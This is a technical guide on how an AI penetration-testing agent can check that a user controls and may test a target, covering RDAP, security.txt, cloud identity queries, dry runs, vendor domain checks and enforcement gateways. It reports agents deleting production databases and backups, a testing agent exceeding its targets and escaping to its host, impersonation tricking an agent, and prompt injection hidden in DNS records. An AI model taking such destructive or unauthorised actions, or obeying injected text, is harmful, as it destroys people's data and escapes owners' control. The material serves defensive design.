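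In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth works well when a person delegates to one agent, but not when that agent hands work to others. They found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. Many organisations aren't yet equipped for even the simple case. By the figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software. A service that receives a shared key can't tell which agent is using it or who asked for the work.

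Each step in a chain should reduce the permissions. Suppose Lantern's agent has one helper find duplicate files and another remove them. If both receive Anna's access token, the first can delete files too. Lantern can prevent this without waiting for a new standard by keeping the token on its own server, letting the first helper request only file listings, and letting the second trash only the files on Anna's approved list. It can also log which helper made each request.

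## Read-only probes of the target

Before an agent changes anything, it can look up when a domain was registered, which account its own credentials belong to and how a company has labelled a database. These read-only probes seldom prove a user's claim, but they are better at catching honest mistakes, which DNS, file and OAuth checks mostly miss. Someone who controls both a test database and a live one will pass a proof-of-control check for either, even if they typed the wrong name.

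Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database, which a live service depends on, for a test database and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data-security software, describes 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved.

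### Domain registration data

The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) lets software look up a domain's registration. On 28 January 2025, it replaced WHOIS as the official source for generic endings such as .com. Country-code endings have no common obligation to offer it, and about 60% do, according to IETF's *The current state of RDAP* (2026).

A program sends an ordinary web request to the registry's RDAP server. A shortened answer for shop.example might look like this:

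```
GET https://rdap.registry.example/domain/shop.example

{
  "objectClassName": "domain",
  "ldhName": "shop.example",
  "status": ["client transfer prohibited"],
  "events": [
    {"eventAction": "registration", "eventDate": "2019-03-04T10:12:00Z"},
    {"eventAction": "transfer",     "eventDate": "2026-12-11T08:30:00Z"}
  ],
  "entities": [{
    "roles": ["registrant"],
    "vcardArray": ["vcard", [
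      ["version", {}, "text", "4.0"],
      ["fn",  {}, "text", ""],
      ["org", {}, "text", "Berg Lamps Ltd"]
    ]]
  }],
  "redacted": [{
    "name": {"description": "Registrant Name"},
    "method": "emptyValue"
  }]
}
```

The registrant's name (fn) is empty because the registry has redacted it. *RFC 9537* (Gould, Smith and colleagues) defines the "redacted" list so that software can tell hidden data from data that nobody supplied. A server can remove a field, empty it, shorten it or replace it, for instance with an anonymous forwarding address. Lantern's software should treat the original value as missing in all four cases. If it compares Anna's email address with a forwarding address, it will report a meaningless mismatch.

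Most domain registrations now hide the person behind them. WhoisFreaks, which sells registration data, found contact details redacted for 94.4% of domains newly registered in March 2026. Sometimes the registrant on record is a proxy company, and a program that doesn't check for this would mistake the proxy for the shop's owner.

The organisation's name is visible more often. Under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), which binds registrars and registries for generic top-level domains, an organisation entered in the organisation field counts as the domain's registrant. The registrar publishes the name only if the registrant agrees.

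An RDAP record can contradict a user's claims about a domain, but it can't confirm that she controls it, because an impostor can also read the record and claim to be from Berg Lamps Ltd. If the user says she has run the site since 2015 but the record shows a first registration last month, the agent should ask her about it. The explanation may be innocent. For example, a web designer may have registered the domain in the designer's own name.

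The dates are useful even when every name is hidden. In the example, the domain moved to another registrar on 11 December. Lantern can't tell from this whether the shop also changed owners, but it has a reason to postpone an intrusive test for a few days.

When a registrar hides a registrant's email address, ICANN requires it to publish a forwarding address or a link to a web form. Lantern can use either one to tell the registrant about a planned test, but it shouldn't count a reply as proof of control, since certificate authorities had to stop using messages to registered contacts for that purpose.

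### security.txt and testing policies

Many websites publish a file called security.txt for people who find security flaws. Foudil and Shafranovich, in *RFC 9116*, specify its format and its location under /.well-known/. The shop's file might contain this:

```
GET https://shop.example/.well-known/security.txt

Contact: mailto:security@shop.example
Policy: https://shop.example/testing-policy.html
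Canonical: https://shop.example/.well-known/security.txt
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
```

Foudil and Shafranovich warn that neither the presence nor the absence of such a file grants or denies permission to test the site. The file covers only the host that served it, so this one doesn't apply to stock.shop.example. Nobody should use its contents after the expiry date.

The page behind the Policy line can matter more, because some companies publish terms there under which anyone may test their systems. If the shop's policy allows outsiders to test the login page but forbids automated scanners, Lantern has permission for a careful manual-style test of that page, whoever the user is. A testing policy is the only public record here that can confirm permission. It may also forbid the scan the user asked for.

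Someone who has broken into the site can rewrite both pages, so Foudil and Shafranovich recommend that organisations sign the file and that researchers verify the signature and check earlier copies. A very recent policy that allows everything is a bad basis for a test. Lantern should also limit how much it downloads, and Foudil and Shafranovich suggest refusing files above 32 kilobytes. It should treat the text as information, never as instructions to the agent.

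### Identity queries with supplied credentials

An agent that works on cloud systems often receives a credential when the user sets it up. It can ask the provider whose credential this is. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has a command for this:

```
$ aws sts get-caller-identity
{
    "UserId": "AIDASAMPLE7TOMAS",
    "Account": "123456789012",
    "Arn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/tomas"
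}
```

The last line is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which identifies a user, a role or a resource. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the query needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly forbidden it, because a refusal would contain the same information. The agent can therefore always run it first.

The query is most useful for detecting that the agent has the wrong target. If the user said the test account ends in 4471 and the query returns one ending in 9012, the agent should stop. An account can also have a readable name, or alias, which the server automation tool Ansible can retrieve with its *amazon.aws.aws_caller_info module* if the credential has permission to list aliases. The module's documentation gives the example "acme-production", which would be a clear warning to an agent that expected a test account.

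A matching answer confirms that the credential belongs to that account, but it is weaker evidence about the person. When a program temporarily takes on a role, the ARN ends with a session name that the program normally chooses, so "anna-berg" in that position doesn't show that Anna is involved.

For a code repository, the agent can ask GitHub which role a user has:

```
$ gh api /repos/berg-lamps/website/collaborators/anna-berg/permission
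{
  "permission": "write",
  "role_name": "maintain",
  "user": {
    "login": "anna-berg",
    "permissions": {"pull": true, "triage": true, "push": true,
                    "maintain": true, "admin": false}
  }
}
```

GitHub documents only four values for the "permission" field, which shows the maintain role as "write" and the triage role as "read", so software should also check "role_name". GitHub reports the user's highest role from any source, without distinguishing a role granted in this repository from one granted across the organisation. If a company gives all its programmers write access by default, "write" shows very little about who is in charge of the website.

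Tanna (2025), in *What level of access do I have on that GitHub repository?*, found that the query for access level fails with status 403 unless the requester can push changes to the repository. If a user claims to maintain the code but their own credential produces this error, the claim needs explaining.

Of these probes, this one comes closest to confirming a claim of control, because the provider reports the role. But the query returns the role of any account named in it, so Lantern must take the name "anna-berg" from a completed OAuth sign-in and not from the chat, where an impostor could type it.

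### Dry runs and policy simulations

A dry run asks a service what would happen if the agent made a request. Here the agent asks about shutting down and deleting a virtual server:

```
$ aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890 --dry-run

An error occurred (DryRunOperation) when calling the TerminateInstances
operation: Request would have succeeded, but DryRun flag is set.
```

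The server is still running after the dry run. According to AWS's *dryRun*, a credential without the necessary permissions gets the error UnauthorizedOperation. A credential with those permissions gets a different error, so a program that treats every error as a refusal will wrongly conclude that the credential lacks permission.

This dry run tests permissions but doesn't list which websites would go down with the server. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, has a more thorough dry run that puts a request through almost all its normal processing and returns the result without saving it. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that add-on checks called admission controllers could still cause side effects, so the dry run goes ahead only if all of them declare they have none. Some things still go untested. For example, the Knative project, which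 extends Kubernetes, notes that its dry run doesn't contact external systems.

Support for dry runs varies between services and even between commands. Amazon's data-streaming service Kinesis added a dry-run option only on 1 September 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026). The agent must check that the exact command supports the option, because a service that ignores unknown options would carry out the deletion.

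Where there is no dry run, a simulator may help. AWS keeps its access rules in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system, and the IAM policy simulator works out what those rules would allow, without sending the request to the service concerned:

```
$ aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
    --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/tomas \
    --action-names rds:DeleteDBInstance \
    --resource-arns arn:aws:rds:eu-central-1:123456789012:db:orders-test
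{
  "EvaluationResults": [{
    "EvalActionName": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "EvalDecision": "allowed"
  }]
}
```

The decision can also be a denial. In a sample from LocalStack's *IAM Policy Simulator*, a request to delete a storage bucket returns "implicitDeny" because no rule grants it. An "explicitDeny" means a rule forbids the action. The agent should take an explicit denial more seriously, since somebody at the company probably wrote the rule on purpose.

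AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* states that the simulator's results can differ from those of the live system. The simulator doesn't evaluate resource control policies, a type of company-wide rule, and it accounts for real conditions such as the caller's IP address only if someone supplies them.

A refusal can be evidence against a user's claim to be the administrator, but administrators sometimes misconfigure permissions. Columbia University tells its AWS users that an unintentionally restrictive policy can cause refusals. An "allowed" result confirms only that the credential has sufficient permissions.

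### Tags and owner fields

Companies attach labels, or tags, to their cloud resources to record details such as each resource's purpose, responsible team and budget. An agent can read these tags without opening the data in the resource.

Tags can easily be wrong. A programmer may copy a setup file from a live system and forget to change "production" to "test", or a team's name may stay on servers after the team dissolves. A dishonest user may also be able to edit the tags just before the agent reads them. A tag that matches the user's claim is therefore weak evidence of ownership, but a mismatch is a good reason for the agent to stop.

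### A request to delete a "test" database

Suppose the shop has grown and now employs several programmers. One of them, Tomas, asks Lantern's agent to delete "the old test database, orders-test". The agent runs the identity query shown above and gets the account number that Tomas gave. It then reads the database's tags and the number of connections to it:

```
$ aws rds describe-db-instances --db-instance-identifier orders-test \
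    --query "DBInstances[0].TagList"
[
  {"Key": "environment", "Value": "production"},
  {"Key": "owner",       "Value": "payments-team"}
]

$ aws cloudwatch get-metric-statistics --namespace AWS/RDS \
    --metric-name DatabaseConnections \
    --dimensions Name=DBInstanceIdentifier,Value=orders-test \
    --start-time 2026-12-12T08:00:00Z --end-time 2026-12-12T10:00:00Z \
    --period 3600 --statistics Maximum
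{
  "Label": "DatabaseConnections",
  "Datapoints": [
    {"Timestamp": "2026-12-12T08:00:00Z", "Maximum": 38.0, "Unit": "Count"},
    {"Timestamp": "2026-12-12T09:00:00Z", "Maximum": 41.0, "Unit": "Count"}
  ]
}
```

Tomas works on the website, not in the payments team, and something opened as many as 41 connections to this supposedly old database within the last hour. Even so, the simulator reports that he can delete it.

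Several explanations are plausible. Tomas may have meant orders-test-2. The database may have started as a test and gone live without being renamed. Or the tags may be left over from a template, and the connections may come from a monitoring program that nobody switched off.

This example uses assumed numbers to show how much the probes should worry the agent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests to delete a test database actually concern a live one, and that tags are right 90% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of live databases and 20% of test databases had traffic in the past hour, and that tag errors are unrelated to traffic.

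| What the agent finds | Live databases | Test databases | Chance that the database is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Production tag | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Production tag and traffic | 17.1 | 19.6 | 47% |
| Test tag and no traffic | 0.1 | 705.6 | 0.01% |

Even with both warnings, Tomas is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The agent should still stop and ask, because a question takes a few minutes and the shop could lose its orders if he is wrong. A fixed rule such as "stop if the target is probably live" would have allowed this deletion.

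The agent can report the two tags and the connection count to Tomas and ask him to check the name. If he insists, it should ask the payments team, using contact details from the company's directory. The agent doesn't need to read customers' orders to settle the question. If the team says the tags are wrong, it can correct them, and the agent can then save a final copy of the database before deleting it.

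### Working credentials and permission

Every technical test that the agent ran on Tomas's credential succeeded, but that shows access, not permission.

These probes can't reveal that a credential is stolen. A thief who copies Tomas's key gets the same answers from the identity query, the dry run and the simulator as Tomas does, because the provider checks the key and not the person holding it. For the same reason, if several programmers share a key, Lantern can't tell which of them is asking.

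The credential may also be too broad. This is probably the most common problem, because it requires no wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Presumably nobody who granted that access meant to let the agent delete months of work.

An agent may also find a credential that nobody gave it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) adds that the agent was working on a routine task for the startup PocketOS, used a key it had found in the code, and also deleted the backups. A dry run with that key would presumably have succeeded, so the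 agent needed a rule against using the key at all, even for a harmless-looking identity query.

### When a probe is itself an intrusion

When the agent fetches the shop's home page, it does only what thousands of customers do every day. But trying a password, even once and only to see whether it works, is an attempted break-in if the user is lying about owning the shop.

Port scans fall between the two. The agent checks a server's ports one at a time to see which have programs listening. The scan changes nothing, but attackers often start the same way, and the server's operator can't tell that the agent means no harm. Lantern should treat a port scan as part of the security test and wait until the proof-of-control checks have passed and it has permission.

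Some requests that look like reading also change things. Opening an email can mark it as read, so that its recipient overlooks it. A program that takes a message from a queue may hide it from the system that was supposed to process it. On badly built websites, following a link can delete a record, so an agent that explores an online shop's administration page by opening every link could delete all the shop's products.

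Others cost money or slow the target down. Some data services charge by the amount of data a query scans, so counting the rows in a huge table could lead to an unexpectedly large bill. Dry runs of requests to AWS's encryption key service count towards the same limits as real requests. An agent that runs thousands of them could make the service refuse the shop's genuine requests.

Probes leave traces as well. The encryption service records every call in the account's log, including dry runs, and a burst of refused requests can look like an attacker with a stolen key. The agent should identify itself in its web requests and give a contact address so that a worried administrator can ask about them. It should check only whether the credential allows the action the user requested, rather than try one action after another to find out what the credential can do.

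### An order for probing

The agent should start with sources that are open to everyone and move to private ones only as far as the task requires:

| Step | Probe | Most it can show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RDAP record | The claim conflicts with the registration | The dates or names conflict with the user's account |
| 2 | security.txt and testing policy | The policy permits this test, or forbids it | The policy forbids the test |
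| 3 | Identity or role query with the supplied credential | The credential has this role or belongs to this account | The account, alias or role is not the expected one |
| 4 | Tags, owner fields and traffic levels | This is probably the wrong target | Any of them conflicts with the request |
| 5 | Dry run or simulation of the requested action | The credential can perform the action | The service refuses |

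Steps 1 and 2 apply to websites, so an agent cleaning up a cloud account can begin at step 3. Before that step, the agent should have a reason to think the user has the right to share the credential, such as a completed OAuth sign-in. If the user has pasted in a key and can't explain where it came from, the agent should stop after checking the public records, because even an identity query would use somebody else's key.

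"Stop" here means that the agent asks a person instead of looking for more evidence itself. An agent that doubts it has permission shouldn't open the database to see whether the orders look real, because if Tomas had no right to send it there, doing so would expose customers' names and addresses to someone who shouldn't have them. After a refusal at step 5, the agent also shouldn't search for another credential that works.

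## How AI security-testing products verify their targets

Companies already sell services like the imaginary Lantern, in which software attacks a website the customer names and reports the weaknesses it finds. AWS Security Agent, now part of AWS Continuum, can test sites on AWS's own cloud, on rival clouds and on customers' own machines. Aikido, Strix and Pensar sell similar agents. Snyk doesn't describe its product, Snyk API & Web, as an agent, but warns that the tests can look like malicious attacks, so Snyk needs the same evidence about its targets.

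All five products accept a DNS record, and all except Strix list placing a file on the site as an alternative. The comparison is based on AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, Aikido's *Domain Verification*, Snyk's *Verify domain ownership*, Strix's *Verify a domain through a connected DNS provider* and Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, with a few details from the companies' other pages. "No rule given" means only that the documentation cited here doesn't include one.

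| | AWS Security Agent | Aikido | Snyk API & Web | Strix | Pensar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | TXT record, file ("HTTP route"), private network | TXT or CNAME record, file | TXT or CNAME record, file, meta tag | TXT record | TXT record, file |
| Before the check passes | No tests | No tests | Superficial scans only | No rule given | No tests |
| Subdomains | A TXT record or file covers them all | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given | Each name has its own record |
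| Rechecks | At the start of each test for private names, otherwise on request | No rule given | No rule given | No rule given | On request |
| Exceptions | Support staff can verify manually | No rule given | Support staff can help | No rule given | No rule given |
| Date of page (2026) | 3 November; 26 June for rechecks | 25 May, 23 June | 25 October | 22 October | 22 November |

Snyk's rule for unverified domains is worth copying. Until the check passes, customers can run only "Lightning" scans, which look for problems with encryption, HTTP headers and cookies. A site sends most of this information to every visitor's browser, so the scan gives an impostor little they couldn't easily collect themselves. An honest customer can use these scans while the IT department adds the verification record. The check itself is less strict, because Snyk accepts a meta tag, so anyone who can edit the home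 page's HTML can unlock the full tests.

### Control treated as permission

The companies tend to claim too much for a passed check. Snyk describes it as proof that the customer owns the domain and has authorization to test it. Aikido's *Domain verification*, a general page separate from the one on AI tests, states that verification "grants permission to scan". Pensar lists legal protection as a benefit, on the grounds that the check provides evidence of authorization. But an employee who manages the DNS can publish any of these records without asking anyone, and the record would be poor protection if the employer later objected.

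AWS separates the two better. It makes customers responsible for having authorization for every system a test may affect. Its published instructions for coding agents that start these tests tell the agent to first confirm that the user has authorization. The agent can do little more than ask, so this check again relies on the user's word, but the question may prompt an honest employee to check with a manager.

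AWS also provides for the opposite case, in which a customer has permission but not control, such as an outside tester who has a contract but can't publish anything on the client's site. Such a customer can ask AWS's support staff to verify the domain manually, giving the business reason and explaining why they have authorization. AWS has a better reason to allow this exception than certificate authorities had for the open-ended exceptions they abandoned, because a security test, unlike a certificate, depends on permission rather than control. The exception is still risky because the explanation is user-supplied evidence, and AWS doesn't specify how its staff confirm it.

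None of the names these services use would help an administrator much in a relay attack. Pensar looks for its record at _pensar.shop.example and Strix uses the label _strix-verification, but neither name refers to an attack on the site. AWS's file name includes "securityagent", which sounds like something that protects the shop.

### One file for every subdomain

To use AWS's HTTP route, the customer puts a token in a file at a fixed address:

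```
Address:   https://shop.example/.well-known/aws/securityagent-domain-verification.json
Contents:  { "tokens": ["<token from AWS>"] }
```

AWS requests this file over HTTPS and tells customers with public sites to have a valid certificate first. That makes a route hijack harder. But once the check passes, AWS will also test api.shop.example, billing.shop.example and every other subdomain, whereas a certificate authority can't accept a file on one domain as proof of control over its subdomains.

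AWS doesn't explain the difference, but there are practical arguments for it. A modern web application often uses several host names, and some may point to servers with no convenient place for a file, such as those that only answer requests from other programs. A customer without DNS access would need a developer to make a change for each host name.

Wrongly verifying a target may also do less lasting harm than wrongly issuing a certificate, which can remain valid for months. Most of AWS's tests finish within 16 hours. AWS can also link each test to a customer account. It monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the target, and if it detects abuse, it ends every test running in that account.

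These arguments concern the damage after a mistake and don't make the evidence better. The web server at shop.example may hold only marketing pages that an outside agency maintains. Under AWS's rule, the agency could place one file there and have the agent attack billing.shop.example, a system the agency has never been able to log in to. An intruder who broke into the marketing site could do the same and receive a report on how to get further. Hosting companies, plugin authors and intruders can often create a route on a web server, although AWS reasons that only domain owners and authorized administrators can.

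AWS's DNS method also covers subdomains, as the certificate rules allow, but even a DNS record can't show who runs the machine behind each name. Intruder's recent *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* describes how the security company took over five Treasury subdomains by cycling through AWS's rentable addresses. If the Treasury had ordered a test of its whole domain then, the agent could have attacked Intruder's machines.

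AWS lets customers exclude addresses from a test, but a customer who has forgotten about an old subdomain won't think to exclude it. Pensar's approach is safer. In its examples, app.example.com has its own record at _pensar.app.example.com, and its documentation describes a token as authorizing tests of "that specific domain" only. This is stricter than the certificate authorities' rule for DNS records. The customer has to add one more record for each site, which is little extra work if a test takes most of a day.

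### Names on private networks

AWS has a separate method for verifying systems that aren't on the public internet, such as stock software used by staff. The customer first connects the agent to a virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated network within AWS's cloud. AWS then checks only that the system's name resolves to a private address. AWS's *Connect agent to private VPC resources* lists the allowed ranges, which include all addresses beginning with 10 or 192.168. Any organisation can use these addresses inside its own network, and the public internet doesn't carry traffic to them.

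This check uses no token, and the address alone is not evidence about the customer. The evidence is the network connection, because the agent can't reach a private server until someone with sufficient rights in the AWS account lets it attach to the network. A token in the network's private DNS would add little, since the customer may control the responses from that DNS. Each check also covers less than it does on the public internet, because AWS requires an exact name match and doesn't extend the check to subdomains.

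The weakness is that a person can have the right to connect an agent to a network without controlling every machine on it. Several departments may keep their servers on one network. AWS lets one account test systems on a network that another account in the same organisation has shared with it. The department that shared the network may have wanted colleagues to run a reporting program there, and may not have expected an agent to attack the payroll server. A company can also link its network to a supplier's, so a private address may lead to the supplier's machine.

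A stricter service could have the agent fetch a token from the private server before testing it, which would at least show that the customer can change that server. AWS's *TargetDomain*, a page for programmers, describes a rule closer to this one, in which every domain must pass the DNS or HTTP check before a test can use it, with no exception for private networks. Anyone judging AWS's check should therefore test what the product does rather than rely on a single page of its documentation.

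### Old checks and automatic checks

None of the five companies' verification pages sets a maximum age for a check, although certificate authorities can't rely on a check indefinitely. According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, a customer can finish setting up a test of a private system while AWS still can't reach it, and AWS then tries to verify the name at the start of each test. Customers can recheck public domains at any time but don't appear to have to.

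Pensar gives each domain one token that never changes, and recommends leaving the record in place permanently so that future checks pass immediately. A contractor who opened a Pensar account for the shop, published the record and later lost access to the DNS could still pass a new check. A stranger couldn't, because Pensar ties the token to one domain and one customer workspace. The record resembles a standing record for certificates, but it has no end date and no account name that an administrator could recognise.

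Strix's description of a domain includes a true-or-false field called "verified". It also gives the dates on which the customer added the domain and last scanned it, but not the date of the check. An auditor with only this information couldn't tell whether the check took place yesterday or two years ago. The missing date matters more because Strix and Pensar both offer recurring tests, so a single check could justify weekly attacks for years.

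Strix can also publish the TXT record itself if an administrator has connected the company's Vercel or Cloudflare account. AWS has a similar one-click option for domains managed in the same AWS account. These options prevent copying mistakes and avoid the need to send the record to an administrator who might misunderstand it. A record published this way is still evidence of control, because the service can change the DNS only through access the company gave it.

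But automatic checks also mean that a second person no longer sees the request. Any program can use Strix's automatic check if it has a Strix API token with permission to change the list of assets, and coding agents can sign in to get API tokens. An agent with that permission could apparently get any registered domain in the connected account verified without a person looking at it. The administrator who connected the account may have had only one test site in mind. A builder who offers automatic checks should therefore ask a person to approve each new domain before its first test.

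### Richard Fan's findings

In March 2026 the security researcher Richard Fan showed that AWS Security Agent could attack public websites that the customer didn't control. He had found five vulnerabilities in the product, according to tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*.

AWS Security Agent has to work with both the public DNS and customers' private DNS. Its domain check was flawed because the check and the test relied on different DNS views of the same name. AWS could therefore accept a name as the customer's and then send its agent to a stranger's website. This could happen even if the token was strong and nobody had broken into the stranger's site.

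Fan described four of the five vulnerabilities and withheld the fifth because AWS hadn't fixed it yet, which suggests that AWS had already fixed the flaw in the domain check. AWS also addresses this type of gap by now letting tests of private systems reach only names that resolve to the listed private ranges. This rule prevents a public website from becoming the target in this way if AWS applies it to the address the agent actually connects to, but the gap could reopen if AWS applies it only to an earlier lookup.

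AWS's documentation doesn't make clear when the rules changed. AWS still told customers in its May 2026 guide that they could test every subdomain of a verified domain, but the June version requires an exact match for private names. AWS's *Document history*, which runs to 18 August, lists no change to the domain check. A July article by the security advisory firm IANS, *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), includes no response from AWS.

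IANS recommends confirming ownership before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a DNS change or redirect leads it elsewhere. That would catch many changes, but a recheck that resolved the name to the same wrong address would pass every time. It is more important that the check and the attack use the same address.

AWS blocks requests to addresses that the customer hasn't listed. Classmethod's *AWS Security Agent で Cognito 認証を突破する* describes a user's test that apparently failed with a network error because the login service's address wasn't on the list. This block stops an agent from moving to an unlisted site. But if it works by name, it won't stop requests when an approved name leads to the wrong machine.

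Customers can also list outside services, such as a payment company, that the agent may contact but not attack. Blocking by address can't separate an ordinary payment from an attack on the payment page, so this limit presumably depends on the agent following its instructions. Fan's other findings show that this is a weak safeguard. AWS instructs the agent to do as little harm as possible, for example by reading a database's version number instead of deleting a table, but Fan found that it sometimes used a command that deletes a table anyway. He also ran commands inside the agent's own environment and gained access to its host machine.

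The agent's reports also included unredacted passwords it had found. If a mistake in the domain check leads the agent to attack the wrong site, its report could give a dishonest customer a stranger's passwords, even if the test damages nothing.

AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) reports a later flaw, in which a plugin for AWS Security Agent sent data to a storage bucket without verifying who owned it. An attacker might have been able to obtain a customer's private source code and any credentials stored with it. Versions from 1.1.0 onwards aren't affected. Builders therefore have to check who controls the places that receive an agent's data, as well as the sites the agent attacks.

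### Agents that run without a check

A company that hosts a testing product can refuse to test an unverified domain because it runs the software. Someone who runs a testing agent on their own machine doesn't need the company's approval. For example, users can install the open-source agent PentAGI themselves, so they could delete any domain check from its code.

*Red Teaming the AI Red-team* (Pasquini and Bazyli) examined whether a malicious website could attack the person testing it through ten of the most popular agent systems for security testing, including PentAGI. It found design flaws that several of the systems shared. A hostile site might therefore take over an agent that had started on a legitimate target, which is another reason to enforce the list of targets outside the agent.

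A capable team can also build its own agent. Art describes one that the security company Tracebit built and ran against a deliberately vulnerable system on AWS, without needing a testing company to approve the target. Tracebit's purpose in this case was harmless, as it wanted to find out whether decoys would detect an AI attacker.

Checks in commercial products therefore can't prevent AI-driven attacks in general, because a determined attacker who fails Pensar's check can quickly switch to a free program. The checks are still useful against mistyped names, employees who overestimate their authority, and customers who are curious about a competitor. They also keep attackers from using the testing company's product and network. Access to the network would help an attacker because a site's administrator might ignore traffic from a well-known testing company, or spend days finding out who had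 ordered the test.

Fan concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorized AI testing and depend heavily on the companies that sell it. Owners do need those companies to refuse the wrong customers, but Tracebit's experiment suggests that they also have some defences of their own. The decoys, called canaries, raised an alarm when the agent touched them, even when Tracebit had warned the underlying models of possible deception. A canary doesn't stop an attack, but it works whether the agent comes from AWS or an unknown person.

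## Building the checks into an agent, from claim to action

A builder adding these checks to an agent has to divide the steps between the language model and ordinary code. The model suits steps that involve interpreting or writing language, such as detecting that "test my site" depends on a claim of ownership, identifying the site as shop.example, and writing instructions for adding a record in a particular control panel. Code should generate the challenge token, make the lookup, compare the values, store the result and block the action until the check passes.

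The block has to work even if the model notices nothing. Suppose the model overlooks the claim and calls a tool that guesses passwords. If the tool can reach websites only through a gateway, a separate program that approves or refuses each request, the gateway will find no passed check for shop.example and refuse. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines such a gateway as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

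T is the tool call, P is a record of the agent's identity and limits, and Π is the set of rules. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate), and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so no language model is used to make it. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's record has expired, the decision is deny.

The gateway can also hold the agent's credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point". In its experiment, the agent only named the service it needed, and a separate vault supplied the key. The agent completed its task without holding a credential it could leak or misuse.

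### Why code should generate the token

For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times. Irregular estimated their randomness at about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random password of that length. A password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits instead of 120.

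A challenge token made this way could let an attacker pass the check without controlling the domain. Suppose Lantern's model chose tokens with the same bias, and Anna Berg had left an old DNS record at shop.example containing the model's most common token. An attacker who requested a check of shop.example would receive that token 36% of the time and pass without changing the DNS. The attacker would need about three attempts on average.

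A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) thought the problem could be fixed by teaching models to call the operating system's random number generator. Some agents already do this, but not reliably. Irregular found that the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, usually called a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up when asked to "suggest" one.

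Other evidence on models' own randomness is mixed. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably sample from simple distributions, though the stronger ones did well with tools. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured 3 and 7 when picking small whole numbers, positive or negative, but spread their choices of four-digit PINs almost evenly. Even a uniformly random PIN would be far too short for a token. Newer models may do better, but a builder has no reason to rely on them when one line of code calls the secure generator every time.

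### Why code should compare the values

Models are good at working out what people mean despite small errors, but tokens have to match exactly. If the published token lacks its last character, code returns "no match", while a model might accept the user's explanation that the control panel cut it off.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar failure. The experimenters changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's ID number and detected the trick. In a new private channel, it relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The agent was able to check the ID but did so only once, and a check written in code would have run every time.

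In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as automatic approvers of other agents' actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the acting agent's own description, and 98% when they read a summary that trusted code had produced from the actual request. In one case the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an attacker. All 15 models approved this action when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the code's summary.

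A model can therefore be a useful reviewer if code supplies the facts. The 15 models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. Errors of a few percent may be acceptable when a model judges whether a request makes sense, but comparing tokens needs no judgement, and code does it correctly every time.

### Instructions hidden in evidence

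An attacker who controls a domain can use its TXT records and files to give the agent instructions, such as a statement that the check has passed. This is called indirect prompt injection.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if its hidden text made the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

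Real attackers would usually know less than the participants, who could read the agent's conversation before writing their text. But they can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 63%.

Security-testing agents are especially exposed to malicious instructions because they routinely read replies from servers that may be hostile. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that researchers placed instructions in such replies and all 14 variants of the attack worked.

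DNS records can carry this kind of text too. Digital Watch's *Hackers hide malware using DNS TXT records* reports that the company DomainTools found TXT records containing prompt injections. DomainSure's *Can DNS be used to hack AI chatbots* points out that DomainTools hadn't shown that any chatbot had been compromised this way. 0DIN's *Clone this repo and I own your machine* describes an attack in which a coding agent runs a harmful command stored in a TXT record while trying to fix a setup error.

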